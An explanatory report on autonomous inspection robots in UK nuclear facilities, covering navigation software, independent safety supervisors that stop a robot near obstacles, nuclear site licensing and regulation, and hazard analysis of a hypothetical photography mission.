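# Autonomous robots in nuclear inspection: hazards, operating constraints and the limits of external safety supervision

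## What do inspection robots do on nuclear sites, and what does supervising one mean?

An inspection robot is a mobile machine that carries cameras and measuring instruments into places a person would otherwise have to inspect. Nuclear sites have many such places, including stores full of waste containers, ponds that hold spent reactor fuel, and laboratories where radioactive dust may have settled on the floor. The UK's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body in charge of cleaning up the country's older nuclear sites, has 17 sites to decommission, and one of them, Sellafield, accounts for about 85% of the country's nuclear waste (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, *Safe-ROS*, 2025).

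Nuclear sites use inspection robots mainly to limit people's radiation dose, which is the amount of radiation a body takes in, weighted by how much harm that kind of radiation does. Dose is measured in sieverts, but a whole sievert is a very large dose, so people on site use millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, describe the sievert as a measure of "stochastic" risk to health, which means that a higher dose raises the odds of a later illness. Dose also builds up with time, so an inspector who spends ten minutes beside a waste drum receives twice the dose of one who spends five. Having a robot take the photographs instead can avoid that exposure. Benjumea and colleagues give two more reasons to keep people out: contamination, which is loose radioactive material that somebody can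 breathe in or carry out on their boots, and old buildings that may no longer be structurally sound.

Radiation can damage robots too, by degrading their metals, plastic insulation, lubricants and electronics. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) therefore advises designers to work out how long each part will last at the expected dose rate. Three of the six people who wrote that white paper worked at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain.

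### The work

Photography is probably the simplest job. In *Nuclear Inspection Case Study*, Taylor and Benjumea describe a room that contains radioactive material and needs regular inspection, which involves taking high-quality images of specific locations for specialists to study later. They compared several ways of doing this and chose to have a Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot sold by AgileX, drive itself around the room.

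Other robots count containers and measure radiation. *Autonomous Robot Navigation with Rich Information Mapping in Nuclear Storage Environments* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2019) presents navigation software for a container store, where a routine inspection consists of counting the containers, recording their ID tags and taking gamma readings from some of them. (Gamma rays are a type of radiation that passes through container walls.) The software's map records the position of every obstacle. It also records where each container stands and which way it faces, because the robot has to stop where its camera can see the tag.

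Surveying a whole room for contamination is slower. Alpha particles, another kind of radiation, travel only a few centimetres in air, so a detector has to pass close over every surface. *Radiation Surveys in Active Nuclear Facilities with Heterogeneous Collaborative Mobile Robots* (2024) divides this job among three kinds of robot. Small, low robots map the space beneath desks and laboratory equipment. A wheeled robot tows a large alpha detector through the areas where people walk most. A four-legged robot with an arm surveys raised surfaces, opens doors and moves obstacles out of the others' way. For ponds, Anderson and Dennis consider a hypothetical floating robot, driven by propellers, that surveys a storage pond more than 10 metres deep to help with its clean-up.

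Apart from opening doors, these robots mostly just look. They are a safety problem because looking requires them to move among containers that must stay closed.

### Remote control and autonomy

The oldest way to run such a robot is to have a person drive it. Luckcuck and colleagues take their definitions from a standard of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. In remote control, the operator drives continuously while watching the robot with their own eyes. In telecontrol, the operator relies on the robot's cameras and other sensors, and either drives the motors directly or repeatedly gives the robot small goals. People often call both "remote control", which is fine for most purposes because a person chooses each movement in both.

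Autonomy means that software makes those choices. A semi-autonomous robot shares the planning with an operator, who might pick the rooms to visit and leave the route to the robot. A fully autonomous robot carries out the task without human intervention and adapts to the conditions it meets. Luckcuck and colleagues distinguish autonomous systems from automatic ones, using the example of a vacuum cleaner. An automatic cleaner follows the same path around the room every time, while an autonomous one could pick a different path, or not clean at all because someone in the house is asleep.

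A robot that depends on a human driver is of little use where a wireless link is hard to establish, a problem raised in *iFANnpp* (2024), which presents a simulated nuclear power plant for testing robots. Autonomous navigation can also take over routine driving and free the operator for work that needs judgement. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that autonomy can reduce the need for people to enter unsafe areas, but also makes the system's behaviour harder to predict.

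Robots tend to move from remote control to autonomy in stages. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a common route in which engineers start with a remote-controlled robot and hand over a few tasks or decisions at a time, checking each one. They also want remote control to stay available as a backup after the handover. The radio link is then part of the safety argument, so somebody has to show that the link is adequately safe.

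### How an autonomous robot finds its way

Many robots run on ROS, the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, ROS is a layer of software that lets separate programs exchange messages. Each program publishes its results under a named heading, where any other program can read them. An engineer can therefore build a robot's software from ready-made packages, of which the ROS community offers more than 3,000, and can insert a new program between two existing ones without rewriting either.

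The Scout Mini in the work of Benjumea and colleagues shows how the parts fit together. The first part is a lidar, a sensor that sends out laser light and measures the distance to whatever reflects it, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. A program flattens this cloud into a two-dimensional scan, roughly a floor plan of the robot's surroundings at that moment. Errors can enter even at this stage, because every distance carries some noise, shiny surfaces reflect badly, and the scan omits any object outside the band of heights that the program keeps, such as a pipe that juts out above it.

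Another program compares each scan with the one before to calculate how far the robot has moved and turned. Engineers call this odometry. Small errors add up over a long drive, and in a bare corridor, where one scan looks much like the next, its distance estimate can be badly wrong.

To correct for this drift, the robot estimates its position on a stored map. The usual method keeps many guesses about where the robot is, checks how well the current scan fits the map from each one, and gives more weight to the guesses that fit. This can fail when two rows of drums are identical, because the scan fits equally well in both, or when the map is out of date. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that a map becomes less correct whenever the real place changes, and recommend that the robot check for such changes and alert a person if it cannot update the map itself. Taylor and Benjumea think it unlikely that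 a complete map will exist in advance, and *Towards Robotically Supported Decommissioning of Nuclear Sites* (2017) describes mapping without prior knowledge and navigation in poor visibility as problems for decommissioning robots.

The path planner then receives a goal, such as the next place to photograph, and lays a grid over the map in which squares near obstacles carry a high penalty. It searches for a route with a low total penalty, and while the robot moves it keeps testing possible speeds and turns over the next short stretch. How close the robot passes to a drum depends on settings an engineer has chosen. If the penalty for closeness is too low, the planner can choose a route that brushes past the drum. In simulation, Benjumea and colleagues found the robot coming too near to walls and objects so often that they had to adjust the planner's settings, and it still happened afterwards.

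The planner sends the motors a velocity command, which consists of a forward speed and a rate of turn. This command does not include the uncertainty from the earlier steps, so a command to drive forward looks the same whether the position estimate behind it was excellent or half a metre wrong. The chain still corrects many of its own mistakes, because the planner also uses the live scan and can steer around a drum that is missing from the stored map. It is much less likely to correct an error in the scan itself.

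### What a supervisor adds

Suppose someone has moved a drum since the last inspection, and for one of the reasons above the planner sends the command "drive forward" while the drum is directly in front of the robot. A second, much smaller program only reads the distance to the nearest object and raises a stop signal when that distance falls below a limit. A relay between the planner and the motors normally passes each command on unchanged. While the stop signal is on, the relay discards the planner's commands and gives the motors a speed of zero, so the robot stays where it is even if the planner keeps sending "drive forward". When the signal clears, the relay passes the planner's commands through again.

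The small program is a supervisor, an independent safety system that monitors the robot and can override it. The autonomous controller is the larger body of software underneath, which plans and drives in normal operation. Benjumea and colleagues built a supervisor of this kind for the Scout Mini. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend the general arrangement under the names "monitor" and "governor", and they insist that the monitor should be simpler and easier to analyse than the system it monitors. They add that running the monitor on separate hardware may be wise, so that one fault cannot disable both.

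The idea is attractive because it is simple. A supervisor that guards against collision needs no map, route or information about the robot's task. It has so few possible states that engineers can hope to check them all, which nobody can do for the full navigation chain.

In safety engineering, a hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a collision that breaks open a container and spreads its contents. A safety function is something a system must do to prevent a hazard or limit its harm, such as stopping before the robot touches anything. A safety instrumented function is a safety function carried out by sensors, logic and actuators. A safe state is a condition in which the robot can remain without causing harm. Standing still is usually a safe state for a robot in an empty corridor, but it may not be for one that has halted beside something dangerous.

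An automatic supervisor on board the robot differs from a human operator who watches the camera picture and can press a stop button. The operator can recognise trouble that nobody thought of beforehand, but needs a working link, a camera that points the right way, and enough attention left in the second hour of an uneventful inspection to react in time. The automatic supervisor needs none of these, but it reacts only to the hazards that its designers listed. For example, the distance-checking program above would let the robot drive into the wrong room as long as it hit nothing on the way.

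Supervising a planner also differs from making it safer. Engineers can retune the planner, test it for longer, or retrain the image recognition that feeds it. This work is worthwhile, partly because the supervisor then has to step in less often. Anderson and Dennis point out that a protective device which acts too frequently wears out its components and tempts operators to ignore or disable it. Yet an improved planner is still a large piece of software whose behaviour nobody can guarantee in every situation. Anderson and Dennis say that it is not currently feasible to rest a safety claim on the machine-learning components in their pond robot. With a supervisor, the claim does not have to rest on those components, because the supervisor limits the consequences of the planner's unreliability without reducing the unreliability itself.

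### Who is responsible for what

In Great Britain, nobody may operate a nuclear reactor or a spent fuel store without a nuclear site licence. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains that ONR grants the licence to one named corporate body, the licensee, for one defined site, and that the licensee cannot transfer it. At Sellafield, for example, the licensee is Sellafield Ltd. The licensee is responsible for nuclear safety on the site, and this responsibility covers the robots it lets in.

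*A guide to Nuclear Regulation in the UK*, published by the regulator, ONR, states that the industry is responsible for safety and that ONR holds it to account on behalf of the public. ONR does this largely through licence conditions, of which there are typically 36. Most of them set a goal and leave the licensee to work out suitable arrangements for reaching it. The conditions also allow ONR to approve an arrangement, which the licensee then may not change without ONR's agreement, and to set a hold point, at which work stops until ONR consents.

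The main document between the licensee and ONR is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a given place. Licence Condition 14, quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, requires documentation that justifies safety at every phase of an installation's life, from design to decommissioning. The licensee produces the safety case, and ONR's specialist inspectors examine it. According to ONR's *Nuclear site licensing*, they sometimes commission their own tests and analysis to challenge the licensee's arguments.

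The university or company that builds the robot supplies much of the evidence, but it cannot settle the question alone. Anderson and Dennis stress that an analysis of a robot's behaviour is insufficient unless it accounts for the specific task and location, and it is the licensee who knows the location. Contractors who bring a robot onto the site have their own legal duties there under laws including the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The licensee must still oversee them, and under ONR's guidance on Licence Condition 26, inspectors should check that the licensee has enough suitably qualified and experienced people to oversee them.

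Some of these arrangements may soon change. A government task force recommended wide-ranging reforms of nuclear regulation in November 2025, and the government has accepted them. A revised edition of the principles ONR's inspectors use to judge safety cases is due in December 2026.

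## Why is a nuclear site easier to supervise than most places?

The supervisor can safely stop a robot in front of a misplaced drum because the lidar can detect the drum, the relay gives the stop signal priority over the planner, and a robot standing still in a waste store usually does no harm. If any of these were untrue, the supervisor would give little protection, no matter how carefully someone had checked its small program.

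Benjumea and colleagues say their design best suits robots in "bounded, structured environments" with well-defined hazards and operating constraints, such as a ground robot inspecting a nuclear site. In a bounded environment, people know and control the layout, access, occupants and hazards well enough to write them down in advance. Designers must also be able to state the safety properties explicitly. Benjumea and colleagues think this is often feasible in nuclear work, where operations are highly constrained, but may not always be possible elsewhere.

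Anderson and Dennis reach a similar view by comparing nuclear sites with other industries. They write that the UK nuclear industry does not see AI as a mature technology and that a safety case for it can look impossible to build, although carmakers are already adopting it. They respond that a nuclear accident may have worse consequences, but the surroundings are generally well constrained. Worse consequences call for more protection, but constrained surroundings make protection easier to provide, so a strict target in a closed room may be easier to meet than a looser one on a street. Some nuclear jobs also carry less severe consequences than others. A road collision can kill, whereas Anderson and Dennis put the dose from a collision by their own pond robot below 2 mSv.

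### The conditions

A safety supervisor reacts only to hazards that its designers listed before the robot went in. Listing them is easier on a nuclear site because the licensee has already had to analyse the building and its contents for its own safety case, and because an inspection robot usually has one narrow job. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* recommends defining each mission in detail, including the types of hazard the robot may meet. This is much harder to do for a house. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, which compares nuclear inspection with ten other cases, includes a domestic robot whose users can create new behaviours for it, so a complete list of its hazards would have to cover behaviours that don't exist yet.

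Each hazard then has to become a rule a program can check. SMOF, a method developed at the French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS, expresses such rules in terms of quantities a monitor can observe and interventions it can make. The requirement that the robot keep a safe distance from obstacles is too vague for a program to check, so Benjumea and colleagues turned it into an instruction to stop immediately when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres.

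Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) write a similar rule for radiation in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*. Their example robot patrols four points in a nuclear store while a supervisor compares each dose-rate reading with two limits. Above the lower limit the robot slows down, and above the higher one it halts and waits for somebody to retrieve it. They say that slowing down limits the robot's exposure, but a slower robot spends longer in the high-dose area, so the rule may prescribe the wrong action even though it is explicit.

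Many nuclear limits are already numbers, which makes the rules easier to write. *Autonomous Inspection of Nuclear Repositories*, by Lee, Kumar and colleagues, describes a Swedish and Finnish design for burying spent fuel in which each canister may give off at most 1,700 watts of heat. The dose rate at its surface must stay below 1 gray (a unit of energy absorbed from radiation) per hour. UK regulation supplies fewer such numbers than one might expect. Pritchard, Asgari and Farrell (2019) describe it in *Review of Regulatory Issues of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* as goal-setting rather than prescriptive, so project teams generally have to work out safe distances themselves. Luckcuck and Farrell (2020) also warn in *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* that rules written in ordinary language can be difficult to formalise. The published requirements for the Scout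 Mini's inspection mission still use placeholders for the speed limit ("X kmph") and the radiation limit ("R").

The supervisor needs a sensor for every quantity in its rules. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems* (2014) treats sensors as part of a safety monitor. Distance and gamma dose rate are convenient because instruments can measure both from some way off. Alpha contamination is much harder to monitor because a detector has to be close to register it, and by then the robot's front wheels may already have rolled through the contaminated patch. This makes a rule against driving over such patches hard to enforce.

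When a reading breaks a rule, the supervisor's command has to override the planner's. Benjumea and colleagues restrict their approach to machines that allow outside intervention, such as overriding the motion commands or switching the robot to another mode. Whether this is possible depends more on the robot than on the site, but the licensee can refuse entry to robots that don't allow it. In the patrol robot of Abeywickrama and colleagues, the supervisor also overrides the human operator's commands once a reading passes either dose limit.

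A supervisor also needs a safe action to take. The workshop report includes another case, a drone that inspects underground mines. If the drone loses its signal, it cannot switch off its motors, because it would fall, so it has to retrace its path and land. A four-wheeled robot on a level floor stays where it is when it loses power. This gives the designers of a nuclear supervisor a much easier starting point, although it still matters where the robot stops.

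Any action takes time, so the supervisor has to begin early enough. *SMOF*, a paper on the LAAS-CNRS method, bases its rules on a safety margin, which is the room left between the point where the monitor acts and the point where harm occurs. For a moving robot the margin has to exceed the stopping distance. If the robot travels at speed v, the supervisor takes time t to react, and the brakes slow the robot at a constant rate a, that distance is

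vt + v²/2a.

If the reaction takes 0.1 seconds and the brakes slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second needs 17.5 centimetres to stop. That is more than three times the 5 centimetres in the rule of Benjumea and colleagues. At 0.1 metres per second it needs only 1.5 centimetres. An inspection robot can usually move this slowly because there is no traffic behind it, and a slow inspection does little harm when no person is in the room receiving a dose.

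Controlled access keeps the list of hazards accurate. A complete list goes out of date if a contractor leaves a trolley in the aisle. In a room full of radioactive material, the radiation is a reason to use a robot and a reason for people to stay out, and Taylor and Benjumea expect people to interact with their robot only remotely. The supervisor then does not have to recognise people or predict where they will walk.

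An empty place can still be hard to supervise. The workshop report also describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. It doesn't have to avoid pedestrians, but currents push it around, it has no GPS, and its sensor data arrives slowly. A waste store has a flat floor and still air, which probably help the supervisor about as much as the locked door that keeps people out.

### What the inspection mission assumes

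Engineers often write a specification as a set of assumptions and the guarantees that hold if those assumptions are true, which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* calls the assumption/guarantee style. If an assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds, but the program keeps running as if it did. The published plan for the Scout Mini's mission has three such assumptions: the robot has a map of the inspection points, the charging station is outside the room, and radiation levels in the room are stable.

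The robot drives to fixed inspection points on a map, so it does not have to search the room for things to photograph. People can check beforehand that these destinations make sense, so the supervisor does not have to. If a point is wrong, the robot may photograph the wrong drum, and the supervisor will not detect the error. If somebody has put a drum on top of a point, the robot may keep driving towards it and the supervisor will keep stopping it, which prevents a collision but ruins the inspection. When Benjumea and colleagues deliberately moved obstacles from their mapped positions in their laboratory, the robot still stopped, because the supervisor used the live lidar reading and not the map.

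That protection could weaken as supervisors become more capable. Benjumea and colleagues want a future version of the supervisor to guide the robot back to the door, possibly using waypoints stored in the supervisor itself. If those waypoints were wrong, the supervisor could guide the robot into an obstacle unless the distance rule still applied.

Putting the charging station outside the room lets the distance rule apply everywhere inside it. A robot normally has to touch a charger or come very close to it, so a supervisor that stops the robot 5 centimetres from any obstacle would prevent it from docking. Designers could switch the rule off near the charger, but they would then have to prove that it never switches off anywhere else. People can also repair a charger outside the room without going in.

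The robot must always keep enough charge to get out. Under the published requirements, it must recharge when its battery falls below the charge needed to reach the charger plus 5% of a full charge. Suppose the direct route needs 10%, so the robot turns back at 15%. If a fallen pipe forces it onto a route that needs 20%, it runs out of power on the way, even though every part of the system has followed its instructions. Someone may then have to enter the room to fetch it and receive the radiation dose the robot was supposed to prevent.

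Stable radiation levels let engineers mark dangerous areas in advance. Abeywickrama and colleagues treat known hot spots as no-go zones, so the planner can route around them. An unexpectedly high reading is also easy to interpret, since it suggests that the robot is lost, the instrument is faulty or the room has changed. If a container leaks or someone moves a strong source, the stored zones will be in the wrong places. A supervisor can still detect the new hot spot with its own dose meter, but not from the stored zones. Even with the meter, an order to leave by the usual route could send the robot through the new hot spot.

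In all three cases, a false assumption does more damage when the supervisor relies on it. A supervisor that measures distance or dose rate for itself can tolerate a good deal of error in the plan. For the remaining assumptions, Abeywickrama and colleagues propose runtime monitors, which are programs that check a stated property while the robot is working. When a monitor finds that an assumption has failed, it marks the matching claim in the safety case as open again. Their paper implements only the design stage, so the monitors are still a proposal.

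It is not entirely clear that the inspection room is bounded. Taylor and Benjumea describe the same case study as taking place in an "unpredictable environment", without a complete map. The lack of a complete map is compatible with the later paper's list of inspection points, since such a list contains much less information than a map. But an unpredictable room is hard to reconcile with well-defined hazards. Most likely, the room is bounded in some respects, such as its walls and the people allowed in, and uncertain in others, such as where objects are on the floor each day.

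### Four nuclear environments

Anderson and Dennis say only that nuclear surroundings are generally well constrained, and nuclear sites vary widely. A mapped store holds containers in recorded positions. A storage pond has fixed walls, but the robot floats and much of what it could hit is under water. A legacy cell is an old shielded room for radioactive work, and its records may be poor. In a damaged reactor, an accident has changed the layout.

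The table grades these four environments against the conditions. The grades are judgements, not taken from a published scale, and those for the legacy cell and the damaged reactor are mainly inferred from what such places are like.

| Condition | Mapped store | Storage pond | Legacy cell with poor records | Damaged reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can list the hazards | Good: contents and layout are on record | Fair: water and hydrogen add to the list | Poor: contents may be unknown | Very poor: the accident created new hazards |
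| Rules use measurable quantities | Good: distance, speed, dose rate | Good: much the same quantities | Fair: normal levels may be unknown | Poor: some hazards, such as weak structures, have no simple measure |
| Sensors can measure them | Good | Fair: underwater objects need separate sensing | Fair: clutter blocks the view | Poor: debris hides objects and radiation damages electronics |
| The supervisor can override commands | Good | Good | Good if the supervisor is on board | Fair: the hardware may fail |
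| A safe action exists | Usually: stop | Fair: the robot can drift without power | Uncertain: retrieval may be difficult | Often doubtful: retrieval may be impossible |
| There is time to take it | Good at low speed | Fair: the robot coasts before it stops | Fair: a weak floor gives little warning | Poor: debris can shift suddenly |
| Few unlisted people or objects appear | Good | Good | Good for people, poor for objects | Good for people, very poor for objects |

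In a store, the controls that keep people out also help to keep stray objects out. The damaged reactor in the bottom row may have the strictest access rules of all four, because the radiation is so dangerous, but still be full of objects that nobody has listed. These rules protect people from the robot and the radiation, but they do not remove wreckage already on the floor.

Even good records may not describe a site accurately. Lee and colleagues consider robots that International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors could use to check that nobody removes nuclear material from underground repositories. A repository is a new, carefully planned facility, so its records should be far better than those of an old cell. Yet they expect the tunnels to differ from the design and say that some may be undocumented. Excavation can continue while waste is going in, so one tunnel may be full, another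 half full and a third empty. The robot may also lose contact with its operator, and they suggest programming it to backtrack to the last place where it had a signal. An old cell with missing drawings is probably no more predictable than a repository.

Lee and colleagues also suggest comparing a new lidar map with the design at each inspection to find undeclared changes to the repository. A safety team could use the same comparison to check whether the supervisor's assumptions are out of date.

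Nuclear sites range from orderly, mapped stores to damaged reactors, and treating them alike can cause mistakes in both directions. Someone might assume that a supervisor that succeeded in a trial in a mapped store will also work in a damaged reactor. The distance rule might still stop the robot in front of a wall there, but it would not keep the robot off a floor that cannot bear its weight. The opposite mistake is to demand precautions in an orderly store that only make sense in wreckage. In the Hazards Forum's *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, a record of a panel discussion about safety and robots, one speaker wondered whether regulators treated their work differently simply because it was nuclear, and wanted regulation to be proportionate to the robot's working environment.

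The conditions can also hold outside the nuclear industry. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, researchers have applied the SMOF method to a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and one that feeds livestock. This shows that engineers can write rules for an independent monitor in quite different workplaces, though it does not show that those robots are safe. A fenced factory cell may well be easier to supervise than a legacy nuclear cell.

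An environment's grade can also change. A team might drive a remote-controlled robot through a legacy cell to map the floor, measure dose rates and identify what the cell contains. If the survey is good enough and nobody disturbs the room afterwards, the cell becomes more like a mapped store, and an autonomous robot with a supervisor becomes a more reasonable choice. When workers start cutting up equipment there, the map and dose readings begin to go out of date, and the team would have to survey the cell again before relying on them.

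## Which hazards have to be listed before the robot goes in?

The published hazard table for the Scout Mini's photography mission lists six hazards, four safety functions to address them, and detailed requirements for each function. The inspection is hypothetical, but the table is specific enough to check line by line. Benjumea and colleagues took their supervisor's stopping rule from this analysis.

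### Six hazards in one room

The first hazard in the table is a collision that damages equipment and disperses radioactive material. This could happen if the robot's position estimate is off by half a metre and the planner sends it into a drum. If the drum splits, radioactive dust spreads over the floor and into the air.

The safety function is to prevent collisions, and it has 13 requirements. Most of them cover the early part of the chain of events leading to a collision. For example, the robot must know its current position accurately, and its vision system must confirm that it is starting from the planned place. Two apply just before impact. The robot must make an emergency stop when an obstacle comes within a critical distance, and return to its starting position when one comes within a "defined" distance. The table gives no figure for either distance. The second is presumably larger,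 since a robot that has stopped in front of a drum has little room to turn. But if engineers set it too large, the robot will abandon its mission when it reaches a narrow aisle.

A flat battery and a faulty power supply are separate hazards, but either can stop the robot in a hazardous area, and somebody then receives a dose while fetching it. Nine requirements aim to prevent this. The robot must update its estimate of the remaining charge every m minutes, using both the battery sensor and a history of its own activity, so that a faulty sensor is less likely to cause a wrong estimate. The battery monitor must also show 5% less than the estimate. The recharging rule has its own 5% reserve, but the requirements don't specify whether the rule uses the displayed figure. If it does, the two margins add up, and a robot that needs 10% of its charge to reach the charger would turn back with 20% left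 instead of 15%. Neither margin helps against a power fault that gives no warning, such as a connector shaking loose, and none of the nine requirements specifically addresses such a fault.

The fourth hazard is contamination, in which radioactive particles stick to the robot, equipment or people and are then spread further. The fifth is that the particles reach workers who have to retrieve the robot by hand. Both hazards come under the safety function of keeping the robot away from excessively high radiation, which doesn't really fit them. A patch of dust that gives off alpha particles may hardly register on a gamma meter, so the robot could stay within every radiation limit and still carry the dust out on its wheels. Only one of the 12 requirements deals with the dust directly. It calls for thorough decontamination before and after each mission. The others mostly concern measured levels.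 A sensible one compares the robot's reading at its starting position with a level that people have set by hand, which can reveal a faulty meter before the robot sets off.

The last hazard is a navigation failure that sends the robot to the wrong place or damages equipment. The matching safety function, visiting every reachable inspection point, is closer to a mission goal, and its seven requirements do more to complete the inspection than to protect the drums. One of them could even add to the danger, because it requires the robot to take the shortest path to its next point, and that path may cross a high-radiation area, which another requirement forbids. A planner could satisfy both by taking the shortest permitted path, but someone has to specify that rule.

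### Four requirements out of 41

Every requirement in the table belongs either to the supervisor or to the autonomous controller.

| Safety function | Hazards it answers | Requirements | Given to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collision | Collision | 13 | 2: emergency stop; return to start when an obstacle is near |
| Prevent running out of power | Flat battery; power faults | 9 | 1: return to start when the battery is critically low |
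| Avoid excessive radiation | Contamination; contamination during retrieval | 12 | 1: go to the exit when radiation is too high |
| Visit all reachable inspection points | Navigation failure | 7 | None |
| Total | 6 | 41 | 4 |

The total of 41 requirements includes the four general ones that head the groups. Without them, the supervisor is assigned four of 37. Taylor and Benjumea divide the mission's requirements into safety, operational and good-practice ones, and the table has four safety requirements, eight operational and 29 good-practice. The four safety requirements are the ones assigned to the supervisor.

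The emergency stop comes at the end of the causal chain, so it covers a wrong position, an out-of-date map and a badly chosen route. The supervisor's share of one in ten is therefore not a measure of how much protection it provides. The controller's requirements in the table are also much harder to meet, such as "all obstacles shall be correctly identified", whereas the supervisor only has to detect that something is close, without identifying it.

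Even so, the four rules rely on other lines of the table. The supervisor needs an estimate of the charge to send the robot back on a low battery, and a radiation reading to send it to the exit. The table assigns both measurements to the controller. If the supervisor copied the controller's figures, both would act on the same wrong reading, so an independent supervisor needs its own battery gauge and radiation meter. The table also assigns the speed limit to the controller. If the controller breaks that limit, the supervisor's stop could come too late, so it would be safer for the supervisor to check the speed as well.

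Three of the four rules also require the robot to drive somewhere. Benjumea and colleagues built only the stop, and they acknowledge that a hardware cut-off could do the same job, but no simple hardware device could bring the robot back to a door. The three rules that require driving are harder to implement and still have to be built. What the robot should do when two rules apply at once is a separate open question.

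Software alone cannot meet some of the other 37 requirements. One forbids obstacles at inspection points, and another requires radiation there to be within acceptable ranges. Both describe the room, which the robot doesn't control. Decontamination is mostly a job for people. It would be clearer to assign such requirements to the licensee, or to record them as assumptions that somebody checks before each mission.

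The count depends on how analysts word their requirements. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, translated 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress into a structured language that a program can convert into logic. Some sentences were split into several requirements and others specified the same behaviour, which left 117 distinct requirements. The inspection table has a similar overlap, since the rule against an obstacle at an inspection point appears under both collision and navigation.

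Vague words caused more work. An expert on the dressing robot had to decide that "timely" meant within 30 seconds in one requirement and within five ticks of the program's clock in another. The translation took ten weeks. Somebody will likewise have to set the table's unspecified distances and limits before anyone can program the inspection rules.

### How analysts look for hazards

Analysts have several standard methods for listing hazards. They start with preliminary hazard analysis, when little exists beyond a description of what the robot is supposed to do. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, describe an aircraft-industry version in which analysts consider what would happen if each function failed to operate, operated when not wanted, or operated incorrectly. For the function "drive to the next inspection point", incorrect operation includes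 driving into a drum. Anderson and Dennis say this early analysis is probably the most crucial task in the robot's development, and that it can show a planned safety system to be excessive or even unnecessary.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured team exercise that originated in the chemical industry. The team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late" to each flow of material, energy or information across the system's boundary. For the robot's velocity command, "more" means the robot approaches the drum too fast, "reverse" means it backs into the drum behind it, and "late" means a stop command arrives after the impact.

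SHARD, a University of York variant of the HAZOP hazard analysis method for software, distinguishes coarse errors from subtle ones. A coarse error is an impossible value, such as a negative distance, which a program can easily reject. A subtle error is a plausible but wrong value, such as a reading of 40 centimetres when the drum is 10 centimetres away. The supervisor would accept that reading and let the robot drive on.

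The choice of guide words affects what the team finds. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) covers driverless vehicles in a depot and uses four guide words, including "intermittent". If the team applies this word to the Scout Mini's stop signal, it finds a hazard that is easy to overlook. The robot moves again whenever the signal clears, so it could move towards a shiny drum in small steps if the lidar lost sight of the drum in every second scan.

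Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) comes later, when engineers know which parts the robot will contain. They list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects. For example, if the motor driver sticks at full power, the robot keeps moving despite a command for zero speed. It would still hit the drum even though the supervisor's logic was correct, which suggests that the supervisor also needs a way to cut the power.

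Dogramadzi and colleagues put the failure modes they had identified into fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of events lead to a given failure. They found it hard to assign probabilities to the branches because failure rates for software and human error are difficult to obtain. They also warn that even hardware may not match its published reliability in a disaster area.

These methods mostly identify failures and deviations. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also identifies unsafe interactions between parts that are all working correctly, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains. Analysts define the system's boundary, including the people inside it, then work out which control actions could be unsafe and why, and finally write constraints to prevent them.

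An FMEA could easily miss a hazard that arises when no part has failed. On the Scout Mini, for example, the planner and the supervisor read the same flattened scan, which by design omits anything outside a certain band of heights. If a pipe lies below that band, neither reacts and the robot drives into it.

In *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid point out that a machine's decisions can create hazards that an equivalent human-controlled system would not have, for example because the machine lacks a person's understanding of the world. A human driver who saw liquid spreading from under a drum would keep out of it, but a robot's planner would probably treat it as level floor.

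Teams can start from the list of losses and hazards for autonomous mobile systems in *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (2023), although the paper notes that practical guidance on using STPA is still hard to find.

### The task, the place and the rest of the robot's life

Anderson and Dennis advise analysts to cover all of the robot's tasks and every phase of its life, in both normal and abnormal operation. The robot's tasks determine what it can do wrong. A robot that only takes photographs can hit a door, but a robot with an arm for opening doors can also leave a door open between a contaminated room and a clean one.

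The list of hazards changes with the location, even when the task is similar. For their floating survey robot, Anderson and Dennis name three hazards besides collision. Its propellers could splash the pond water, a complete system failure could make it irretrievable, and hydrogen that forms at the pond's surface could explode. The Scout Mini could also become irretrievable, but splashing would not be on the list for a dry store. The distance rule would not prevent a hydrogen explosion, since the danger is presumably a spark, which a robot can produce while standing still.

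A powerful robot arm might also break through containment that would stop a person. Luckcuck, in *Scoping Certifiable Autonomous Nuclear Robotics*, reports that people from nuclear operators, universities and ONR raised this hazard at a 2019 workshop, where they discussed four real robotic systems. They observed that the designers of existing containment had human strength in mind.

The same workshop extended the list to the robot's maintenance, storage, transport, cleaning and disposal. Staff who clean or repair a robot may receive a radiation dose from it even when it has no power. A breakdown may also make the room more dangerous for the people who have to fetch the robot. If nobody plans for disposal, radioactive "dead" robots accumulate at the site.

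Considering the Scout Mini's whole life, including recharging, reveals a gap in its decontamination requirements. The table requires decontamination only before and after each mission, but the robot may have to leave the room partway through to recharge. It could then carry dust to the charger, where people may be working without protection. Either the robot has to be clean before every exit, or the charger has to be in an area that the site already treats as contaminated.

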